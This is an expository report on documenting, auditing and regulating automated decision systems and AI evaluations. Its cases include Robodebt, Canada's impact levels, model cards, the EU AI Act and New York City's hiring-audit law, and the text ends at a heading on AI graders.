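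Ofqual had tested the model on 2019's pupils. Since no teacher rankings existed for that year, it ranked the pupils by their actual exam marks, which gave the model better information than it would have in 2020. Even so, in the larger subjects the model gave only about half to two-thirds of pupils their real grade. The Royal Statistical Society offered experts, but objected to a confidentiality agreement that would have restricted what they could say for five years. In July a parliamentary committee urged Ofqual to publish the model immediately, but Ofqual did not publish the full description until results day. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which reviewed the affair in 2021, thought the regulators had acted with integrity under great pressure, but had put too much confidence in a model's ability to predict one grade for each person.

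### Faults that records could have caught

Robodebt had many ordinary defects besides income averaging. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when an employer's name didn't match. Nobody had tested the screens with users. Requiring someone to sign a written test report before launch would probably have caught all of these defects. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments document the assumptions and data behind such measures and give them to the finance department to check.

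In the Dutch case, someone would have had to defend the use of nationality if the model's inputs had been listed with a reason for each. Ofqual did document its model at length, but too late for outsiders to act on it. A statistician who had seen in June how Ofqual ranked the 2019 pupils could have warned ministers that the accuracy figures were a best case.

Officials already knew about the legal problem with averaging and the wrong done to the Dutch parents, but better documentation could have made the warnings harder to suppress. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wanted draft legal advice either finalised within three months or set aside with written reasons, and wanted advice on the need for legislation attached to proposals that go to Cabinet. Under these rules, an official can still overrule the lawyers but has to sign the decision. The Palmen memo shows that a filing rule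 is also little use when the people embarrassed by the file control it. An AI developer has the same weakness if the release manager can leave an evaluator's doubts about a grader in draft.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada tried to have these questions asked at the start. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. It applied to systems that federal departments built or bought in or after April 2020.

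A department first fills in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. Some questions add risk points: whether the people affected are vulnerable, how long the effects last and whether the department can reverse them, where the data come from, whether anyone can explain the algorithm. Others give credit for safeguards such as consultation, data-quality checks and appeals. The score is the department's risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If it earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points, it deducts 15% of its score. Each quarter of the scale corresponds to one of four levels, with these requirements in the 2019 version:

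| Level | Expected effects | Peer review | Public notice | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0–25%) | Minor, brief | None | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II (26–50%) | Moderate, short-term | One qualified expert, or an equivalent | Plain-language notice | System may decide alone | None |
| III (51–75%) | High, hard to reverse | As for level II | Description of the system, its training data and any reviews | A person | The department's top official |
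| IV (76–100%) | Very high, irreversible | Two experts, or publication in a journal | As for level III | A person | Treasury Board |

Every department has to check its data for unintended bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards, whatever the system's impact level. It also has to consult its lawyers, offer a way to challenge decisions, and publish the completed assessment.

Suppose a Canadian department had proposed Robodebt and scored it at 58%, which is level III. An outside expert would review it, the department would publish how it worked, and a person would decide each debt. At 20 minutes a case, 20,000 cases a week would occupy nearly 180 full-time staff, which would remove much of the saving. But if the department also claimed enough safeguard points, its score would fall to 49% (58 × 0.85), which is level II, and the system could issue debts by itself. Because the department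 marks its own questionnaire, it has a strong reason to be generous about its safeguards.

Officials who kept income averaging out of a Cabinet paper might also have kept it out of an impact assessment questionnaire. Publishing the assessment is probably the stronger protection, because a welfare lawyer reading an honest one in 2015 would have seen the problem at once. Requiring a person to make the decision is a weaker protection than it looks. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, staff handled the cases and still applied a ruinous rule.

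Amendments in 2023 extended the directive to systems that make decisions about the government's own employees. They also required departments to test models as well as data for bias, and to publish the peer review or a summary of it before launch. The Treasury Board amended the directive again in 2025.

There is little evidence on compliance, and most of it is unfavourable. In 2021 the *Globe and Mail* reported that the Department of National Defence had used AI hiring tools without completing an assessment. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government, when the federal website listed fewer than 20 assessments. That gap overstates non-compliance, because many of the tools fall outside the directive, either because they are too old or because they don't make decisions about anyone. Even so, an outsider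 can't tell an exempt system from one whose owners ignored the rule. The EU later required a comparable assessment of fundamental rights for some high-stakes systems. Impact levels could also help decide which AI tests need ethical review.

### Records of the whole process

Much research on accountability in these years tried to make models explainable. This would have helped very little with Robodebt, because its central calculation was a division. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argued that problems often begin outside the model, in an organisation's assumptions and its purpose for using the model, so records should cover the whole process.

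One approach to reviewing automated decisions comes from English administrative law. A judge reviewing a minister's decision asks whether the minister had the power to make it, considered the relevant facts and ignored irrelevant ones. The judge doesn't usually ask whether the decision was the best one or how the minister's mind worked. A reviewer can check an automated decision in the same way, without understanding the model, provided the records exist.

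Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. Commissioning covers the system's purpose, impact assessment and procurement. Model building covers the data, training and testing, including options developers rejected. Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences, and investigation covers audits and disclosure. The legal advice on Robodebt belongs to commissioning, and the tribunal's rulings belong to the consequences covered under decision-making. A record of the model alone would include neither.

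While a system is in use, its log has to show what actually happened, because staff often depart from the written procedure. Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything, because a huge archive can hide what matters and expose the people it describes. They want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate to the need, and comprehensible to whoever will review them. This requires guessing who will ask and why, which is difficult when the reader may be a court ten years later. They also concede that records have limited effect unless someone has the power to act on them. The welfare tribunal could review individual debts, but it couldn't make the department apply its reasoning to everyone else.

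### Ethics-based auditing

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines an ethics-based audit as a structured check of whether an organisation or system behaves consistently with stated principles. An audit obliges a company to show that it follows its code of ethics, while publishing the code alone commits it to very little. The auditor may work for the same organisation but must be independent of its normal chain of command.

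They recommend combining checks of why a system decides as it does, what its code contains, and how it affects people. Auditors who examined only Robodebt's code might have found the deleted income but approved the averaging, which worked as its designers intended. They also recommend auditing continuously and using the findings in the next design.

They argue for auditing on practical grounds. Companies have dozens of ethical guidelines but few ways to turn them into tasks, and an audit can make someone answerable for each task. It can also give a trusted outsider access to trade secrets or personal data that the company couldn't publish.

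They acknowledge several limits to auditing. Some definitions of fairness contradict each other, and an audit can reveal that conflict but can't settle it. Frequent releases make it hard to hold a system to requirements fixed beforehand, and how a system behaves in testing is limited evidence of how it behaves in use. A company may also cheat, as Volkswagen did by programming its cars to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them. Auditors need access that companies are reluctant to give, including to sensitive data. For instance, an auditor who doesn't know applicants' nationality can't measure whether a model treats foreigners worse. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, draws a warning from workplace safety, where audits can become box-ticking and give everyone a false sense of security.

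The most serious limit is that the organisation may choose the principles the auditor checks it against. Mökander and colleagues defend this as a way to respect local values, and leave legal compliance to other mechanisms. But the Ombudsman's 2017 investigation was close to such an audit, because he was independent, examined the system's rules, and relied on the departments' account of what the law required. Mökander and colleagues answer that an audit's quality depends on the institution behind it. They want regulators to authorise independent agencies to carry out the audits, with the regulators keeping the power to impose sanctions. The Ombudsman could recommend changes to Robodebt but could not order the government to stop it.

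## 2018 to 2024: datasheets and model cards, and whether they changed practice

In 2018, two overlapping groups of researchers proposed standard forms for AI developers to fill in and hand over with their work. A datasheet describes a dataset, and a model card describes a trained model and its test results. Both became well known, and later studies looked at how developers filled them in and whether the forms made any difference.

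### Datasheets

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need the sheet because small differences between two capacitors can have serious effects in a larger circuit. A dataset can likewise cause problems far from where it was collected.

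A datasheet's questions cover seven stages: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. If the chat developer filled in a datasheet for its 10,000 test conversations, it would have to explain whose chats they are, how it chose them, whether those users consented and can withdraw consent, what errors the data contain, what the data should not be used for, and when it will delete them. The questions about people are modelled on medicine, where drug trials now require informed consent and approval by a review board. Those rules followed the gross mistreatment of people who had never agreed to take part.

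Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers moved them to the stages of a dataset's lifecycle where they arise. After taking legal advice, the researchers stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. They want a dataset's makers to read all the questions before collecting any data, because asking for consent then is much easier than going back for it later.

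*Datasheets for Datasets* does not present a datasheet as proof of a dataset's contents or construct validity, though a datasheet may give readers enough information to see that validity is missing. The paper also suggests that datasets that change very often will need different questions. Evaluation logs that grow by 10,000 conversations a week probably fall into this group.

### Model cards and results by group

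*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page document with nine sections covering the model's basic details, intended use, factors that might affect its performance, the measures chosen, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the part on uses to avoid.

The main demand is that developers report results for separate groups of people as well as an average. Car makers and drug companies had learned the need for this after women were harmed. Crash tests included dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drug trials with only male participants had led to women taking overdoses, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring trial results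 broken down by age, race and gender.

Mitchell and colleagues also want model cards to report results for combinations of groups. They cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which a Black woman accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people it hired were men who worked in the factory, so a Black woman had no chance of a job.

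Suppose the chat developer sorts its 10,000 conversations by the user's age and by topic, and counts the failed replies:

| | Other topics | Health | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 72 of 7,200 (1.0%) | 27 of 1,800 (1.5%) | 99 of 9,000 (1.1%) |
| Teenagers | 18 of 900 (2.0%) | 15 of 100 (15.0%) | 33 of 1,000 (3.3%) |
| All users | 90 of 8,100 (1.1%) | 42 of 1,900 (2.2%) | 132 of 10,000 (1.3%) |

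The version's overall failure rate is well below the 2% limit, but about one in seven replies to teenagers about health fails. Sorting by age alone gives a failure rate of 3.3% for teenagers, and sorting by topic alone gives 2.2% for health, so neither would cause much alarm. The sample includes only 100 conversations with teenagers about health, so the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate runs from about 9% to 23%. The developer should collect more of these conversations, but it already has enough evidence to hold the release.

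To make this table, the developer has to know which users are teenagers, and it may have no good way to find out. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that labels such as race and gender are sensitive, and they want privacy and legal experts to help decide which groups a developer may responsibly infer.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" included two sample cards. One showed that a program for detecting smiles in photographs was wrong far more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it gave other groups that label. The other covered a tool for detecting abusive comments. The tool's first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already discovered, and its fifth version did much better. A card published with the first version might have disclosed the problem before users found it.

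A model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this, and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They suggested outside audits as one of several additional safeguards.

### What developers filled in

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed every model card that was on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in October 2022. Only 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models had a card, but the idea had caught on in the sense that these models accounted for about 90% of downloads.

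Using a keyword search, Liang and colleagues found a section on training in 74% of model cards, but one on limitations in only 17% and on evaluation in only 15%. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, only 47% had an evaluation section and 39% a limitations section. Developers who did report results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that model cards were mainly designed to provide. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling.

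*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later examined 100 cards from the same site and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, though only about 60% named uses to avoid. Practice may have improved, but the two studies chose and scored their cards differently, and a card can list metrics without breaking them down by group.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in November 2022, in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. For 16 of the models, average weekly downloads rose by 29% over the next three weeks, with no significant change in a comparison group. For the other 26, downloads rose by about 2%, much the same as in the comparison group. The researchers suspect that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the larger batch. Even a clear rise would show only that cards attract users, not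 that they make users more careful.

### Whether documents change decisions

Karen Boyd studied what engineers do with a datasheet. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, defined ethical sensitivity as a tendency to notice, analyse and act on the aspects of one's work that affect society. In a laboratory study published in 2021, Boyd compared engineers who had documentation for a dataset with engineers who did not. According to the summary in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), engineers with documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted, but those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked. Both groups struggled to form a concrete plan of action.

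The study therefore provides evidence that datasheets help people notice problems, but not that they help solve them. It also suggests that a colleague who asks the right question can help in much the same way. Such questioning is close to what bank regulators meant by effective challenge.

Winecoff and Bogen work at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil society group. They reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with empirical findings. Only eight of the 37 frameworks came with such findings, and most of the others had at best a worked example. They identify four ways in which documentation is supposed to help, with uneven support:

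- It could tell later users what a dataset or model is suitable for. Practitioners say they want this, but many public cards omit limitations, and some give the wrong licence.
- It could help teams work together. Studies found that many practitioners skim a document and then ask its authors for a meeting, so it works better as a starting point than as a complete account. Writing documentation also helped some teams discuss how to label people's gender.
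- It could prompt ethical reflection. Besides Boyd's study, there is one of Wikipedia communities, which made better-informed decisions about AI systems when they treated documentation as a joint exercise.
- It could improve development and oversight generally, by making engineers justify their choices, preserving knowledge when staff leave, and giving auditors something to check. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on the opinions of practitioners and of the people who designed the forms.

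Winecoff and Bogen found little evidence that directly links documentation to better governance. Few studies have looked for it, so the lack of evidence is a weak reason to conclude that documentation doesn't work.

### Late forms, rushed authors and missing readers

The objection that people fill in these forms late, in a hurry and for no real readers is largely true. Winecoff and Bogen report that engineers forget what they didn't write down during development, so reconstructing it afterwards is slow and error-prone. Engineers in a hurry copy text from other systems' documents or leave questions blank. Their promotions depend more on products than on paperwork, and the people who benefit from a document are often not the ones who write it.

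Some people do read datasheets and model cards, but many of them would rather talk to the developers. They usually can't when the model comes from another company, so the document may be all they have.

Software can fill in some fields as the work happens. In Liang and colleagues' data, model-building tools had apparently written about 85% of the few environmental impact sections. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) has an AI model fill in a set of fields from a dataset's research paper. If the model marks the dataset as intended for pre-training (the first, broad stage of training), it must justify the answer and cite where the paper supports it. A person can check these entries quickly, but the method can't recover what the researchers never wrote down.

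Gebru and colleagues opposed any automation of datasheets because they wanted the makers of a dataset to think about it. Their objection is strongest where a document has to give reasons. Software can record which version of a grader the chat developer used and when, but a person has to explain why a 2% failure rate is acceptable. Winecoff and Bogen warn that these manually written parts, which often matter most for judging harm, are also the most likely to go out of date.

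Making approval depend on the record addresses the lack of time. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations typically prioritise documentation only when a regulation or a client requires it. If the chat developer's release manager won't approve a version without results by group, someone will find time to produce them. The EU's AI Act similarly requires a technical file for high-risk systems. The evidence for this is indirect, because people may still fill in a required form badly, and staff focused mainly on compliance can miss problems that the rules didn't foresee. The manager therefore has to be willing to send back a poor answer.

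The last remedy is to specify whom each document is for. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that one short card would serve seven kinds of reader, from software developers to people harmed by a model, which was probably too many. A release manager needs to know the failure rates and how uncertain they are, while a user with a complaint needs to know whom to contact. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), one of several newer forms made for evaluations, presents the same information differently to each kind of reader. Such forms also give safety evaluations a dedicated place, which *EvalCards* (2025) found missing from model cards.

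### NIST's draft templates

In July 2026 NIST published a draft standard for public documentation, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). NIST calls it a "zero draft", a proposal that it will hand to standards bodies to develop further. Any resulting standard would be voluntary.

Much of Amironesei and Dunietz's guidance is a response to the sceptic. They advise organisations to start documenting during design, divide the writing among the people who know each part, and appoint a coordinator. They suggest recognising the work in performance reviews and pay. They also advise writers to consider what their readers will want to act on, and to ask those readers whether the document helps.

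The templates themselves demand very little. NIST provides a base template and a more detailed "default profile", which others can adapt to a particular industry or level of risk. The main fields for a model are:

| Field | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying details | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms; otherwise recommended |
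| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

A developer could therefore identify its model, publish nothing else, and truthfully claim to conform to the base template. Even under the default profile, it could leave out every test result, and results by group, margins of error and outside evaluations are all optional. One recommendation that would particularly help readers of automated assessments is that developers describing their evaluation methods should specify which were fully automated, which people carried out, and which combined the two.

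The dataset template also requires only identifying details, but its default profile is stricter. Under that profile, a dataset's makers must describe what the dataset contains and how they built it, and disclose any personal information they know is in it. If the dataset has a defined purpose, they must also report how they checked that it is suitable for that purpose.

Such loose rules can be defended because the templates have to work for a university laboratory as well as a large company, and a hospital or government buyer can insist on a stricter profile. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* supports profiles for this reason. The organisation, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, also wants plain language, because otherwise a company can disclose information that few people can interpret. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised an earlier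 outline for its attention to different audiences. But until someone writes and enforces a stricter profile, the templates will mostly help developers who already want to report their results, and the sections that most developers left out in 2022 will remain optional.

NIST accepted comments until 16 September 2026 for a further, possibly final, revision. The most substantial objection is that the 2026 draft covers only datasets and models. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) had proposed dropping documentation of whole AI systems, and the draft leaves out even the filters that check a chatbot's replies before users see them. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center argued that many of the most serious risks come from interactions between components. For instance, if a chatbot's developer tests its model without the filters,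 the published failure rate may be far from the rate users experience. Amironesei and Dunietz consider documenting whole systems a less mature practice and leave it to future work.

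## 2021 to 2026: legal duties for high-stakes systems and compliance with them

NIST's templates leave nearly everything optional, but New York City and the EU have made audits and records compulsory for some high-stakes automated decision systems. New York City passed a law on hiring software in late 2021 and put it into effect in July 2023. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and goes much further, but its main duties for high-stakes systems won't apply before December 2027. Most of the evidence on how companies respond to such duties therefore comes from New York City.

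### What the AI Act makes organisations produce

The Act calls these systems "high-risk". The term covers stand-alone software for uses such as hiring, education, policing and access to essential services, as well as AI safety components in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Most duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops the system. A few fall on the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it. For example, if a company develops software that ranks job applicants and sells it to a public hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

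The company starts with risk management. The European Commission's *Article 9*, part of an official online edition of the Act, contains the amended rules and requires the company to keep an up-to-date record of the risks its software poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. The record must also show what the company has done about those risks, and the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable. Before selling the software, the company must test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand. For instance, it might decide that the software may rank no more than 2% of licensed nurses below applicants without a licence. An inspector who finds that figure in a dated document can tell whether the company changed the threshold after seeing the result. The thresholds have to suit the system's purpose, but the Act contains no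 numbers, so the company can still choose lenient ones.

The European Commission's *Article 10* applies to test data as well as training data, so it is directly relevant to automated assessment. The company has to account for where its data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, how it labelled and cleaned the data, what is missing, and how it looked for bias. It also has a legal duty to state what it assumes the data measure, which is a question of construct validity. If it trained the software on hospitals' past hiring decisions, it has assumed that managers hired the best applicants, and writing this down makes it easier for others to question. The data must also suit the place of use, so a company with only German data would have to consider whether they fit a hospital in Portugal. For systems built without training a model, these rules cover only the test data.

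All of this goes into a technical file, which the company must complete before it sells the software. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the file's contents, beginning with the system's purpose, its version and how it interacts with other software. The file must also include test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. If the company used an LLM judge to grade the software's written explanations, the results would belong in this file. But the list doesn't include a grader's rubric or error rate, so a company could submit scores without the evidence needed to check them.

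Smaller firms may use a simplified form, but DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) stresses that they must meet the same standard.

The file is for regulators, and the public doesn't see it. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an assessment by an outside body. The hiring company therefore checks its own file and declares that its software complies. A bank under SR 11-7 needed validators with no stake in whether a model passed, so in this respect the Act requires less than American bank supervisors did in 2011.

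The software must also keep logs automatically throughout its life. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives their purposes as spotting risks and major changes, and monitoring the system in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The hiring company has to work out for itself which events matter. The required logs cover only the system's operation, so the record of a test run depends on the technical file.

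Articles 13 and 15 require an appropriate level of accuracy, which the company must state in its instructions to the hospital. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company to design the software so that someone can understand its limits, override a ranking and stop the system. The company must also take account of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily. The hospital then has to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The Dutch childcare benefits affair showed that authority matters, but a recruiter who has it may still accept every ranking when there are 400 applications to read.

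Providers must keep the technical file for ten years after the system goes on sale, but providers and deployers have to keep logs for only six months unless another law requires longer. If an applicant first suspects discrimination after eight months, the record of their ranking could already have been deleted, even though the technical file still exists.

The hospital has to write the last document, a fundamental-rights impact assessment under Article 27, before first using the software. The assessment describes how and how often the hospital will use the system, whom this may affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it, and what the hospital will do if harm occurs. The hospital sends the result to the regulator and updates the assessment when circumstances change. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, the duty applies to public bodies, private firms providing public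 services, and certain others such as banks and insurers. An ordinary private employer could use the same software without writing an assessment. The hospital may also reuse an earlier assessment from a similar case, or one by the provider. This saves work, but the provider has an obvious interest in concluding that its product is safe.

### The delay and the missing standards

These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The main reasons given in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) are that the technical standards were late and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

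The Act uses many broad phrases, such as "sufficiently representative". Harmonised standards, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, define these phrases in terms a company can check. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding duty. In July 2026 DLA Piper still described these standards as expected, including those on risk management, data governance, record-keeping and human oversight.

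The Commission had wanted the delayed duties to begin six or 12 months, depending on the type of system, after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Council and Parliament both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Companies can now plan, but if the standards are late again, they will have to interpret the law's wording themselves or lobby for another delay.

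If the company sells its first copy before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new duties, until it makes a significant change. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The hospital's software would therefore eventually come under the rules, but a private clinic's copy might never do so. For software that changes every few weeks, the exemption's length depends heavily on which changes regulators count as significant, and a company has some reason to put off improvements that would end it.

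### New York City's bias audits

New York's Local Law 144 is much narrower. An employer that uses certain software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check every year whether the software's results differ by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The employer must post the audit results on its website and tell applicants about the software. The employer chooses and pays the auditor, but an auditor doesn't count as independent if it helped to build, sell or use the software, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either.

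The published results include the source of the data, the number of applicants, and each group's selection rate and impact ratio, which is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. If the software gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

This choice can hide a large gap. Suppose the software scores 500 men and 500 women, and 55% of the men and 45% of the women land above the median. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.55 = 0.82, just above four-fifths. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, about 61 will be men and 39 women. The ratio of interview rates is then 0.64.

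The audit also provides no evidence of validity. Software that ranked applicants at random would do well in a large sample because its ratios would be close to 1. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose software scores 0.5 complies by publishing that figure. The idea was that applicants would avoid such employers, and that embarrassment or the risk of a federal investigation would push companies towards fairer tools.

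### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job-seekers in October and November 2023. The researchers drew most of their sample from employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. Students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for an audit report and a notice to applicants. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything they had missed.

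Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice, but only 11 had posted both in a form that met the researchers' reading of the law. The proportions were similar among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, of which 14 had posted audits and 12 notices.

*Null Compliance* warns against reading these figures as mass disobedience. The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces a person's judgement, meaning that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software when only one needs an audit, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using such tools for New York jobs, which is lawful and arguably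 a success for the law. Others may have emailed their notices to people after they applied, and the students could not have seen those because they did not apply.

The researchers call this situation "null compliance", when an outsider finds nothing and cannot tell whether the employer broke the law. The compliance rate depends on how many employers the law covers, which is unknown. The study's results are consistent with a rate of 100% if, of the 267 employers with vacancies, only the 14 that posted audits used covered software, and with a rate of about 10% if half of the 267 used it.

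The audits that employers published were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, although the software in the published audits may really be fairer. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had removed a report with two low ratios from its website before the students began.

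Employers have a financial reason not to publish poor ratios. A single continuous violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a poor ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination claim. *Null Compliance* could not prove that employers suppress bad results, but the published ratios are what one would expect if they did. The average of the published ratios is therefore not a reliable estimate of how fair hiring software is.

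The law also helped applicants very little. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. When they thought they had found an audit, they were right 31% of the time. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its software.

The city keeps no central collection of audits, so later researchers had to search for them too. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and reported extensive difficulties finding them. More audits had appeared since the Cornell study, but nobody could calculate a compliance rate from them either, because there was no list of covered employers.

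In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. This low number is unsurprising, since applicants can't complain about software they don't know was used.

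### Rules governments set for themselves

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency has to test it, write an impact assessment, and have someone in the agency who didn't develop the system review it. Afterwards the agency has to monitor the system, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. An agency without access to a vendor's model can test it by sending queries and examining the answers, as most automated assessments do. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing.

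The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires only disclosure. A department publishes a record for each tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about them. The record covers what the tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses, what part people play in the decision, and what risks the department has identified. A department that has never tested its tool can state this in the record and continue using the tool.

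The UK government made these records compulsory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025, 33 were public, according to a March 2025 report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. In a National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, 37% of 87 public bodies had already deployed AI. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many AI tools need no record and some tools that need one don't use AI, but 33 is still low for a whole government.

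The available American figures come from an earlier memorandum, which M-25-21 replaced. In December 2024, federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI and classed 227 of them, about 13%, as affecting rights or safety. Some of the other uses may also belong in that group. But because agencies list even the uses they consider harmless, a journalist can question a doubtful one, whereas someone looking for a missing British record has no such list to check.

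### Who decides whether a rule applies

All four sets of rules let the regulated party make the first decision about whether it is covered. They differ in what an outsider can find when the answer is no:

| Rules | Who decides | What remains if the answer is no | Compliance figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer | Nothing | 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit in late 2023 |
| AI Act | Provider | A written assessment and an entry in an EU database | None before December 2027 |
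| M-25-21 | Federal agency | An entry in the agency's public list of AI uses | 227 of more than 1,700 uses classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, under the earlier memorandum |
| UK transparency records | Department | No public record | 33 records by January 2025 |

A low count of disclosures is nearly impossible to interpret, because an employer or department that discloses nothing may be exempt or may be ignoring the rules. The compliance data therefore don't show that most employers or departments break these rules. This ambiguity protects careless organisations and is unfair to careful ones, since an employer that correctly decided it was exempt looks the same as one hiding a bad audit.

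The AI Act, as written, deals with this better. A provider can claim an exemption for a system used in a listed field, such as education, if it decides that the system poses no significant risk. But it has to write down its reasons before the system goes on sale and register the system, and regulators can demand the assessment. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Systems that profile individuals can't use the exemption, so the software that ranks the hospital's applicants stays covered regardless of how much weight recruiters say they give it. Nobody yet knows how honestly providers will use the exemption, but registration will at least give regulators a list of those that have used it.

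*Null Compliance* recommends tying the law to the software's purpose. Any tool that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking would need an audit, whatever the employer claims to do with the score, and all audits would go to one public collection in a standard format. This would cover some harmless tools, whose owners would pay for audits that achieve little. But a rule that depends on how much weight people give a score is very hard to enforce, because only the people using the score know how much weight they give it.

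A rule for automated assessments of AI models could easily repeat New York's mistake. If it covered only tests on which a release "substantially" depends, the chat developer could argue that the rule doesn't apply because its managers treat the 2% failure limit as one consideration among many. An inspector could determine whether a test was covered by reading the release manager's email if the rule instead applied to every test whose score reaches that manager.

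## From 2023: AI models as graders and the measurement of their errors

The 1.5% failure rate reported to the chat developer's release manager is only as reliable as the AI grader that produced it. An AI grader has to interpret a rubric, so someone must measure how often it does so incorrectly, as exam boards did with essay-scoring engines.

### How an AI grader works

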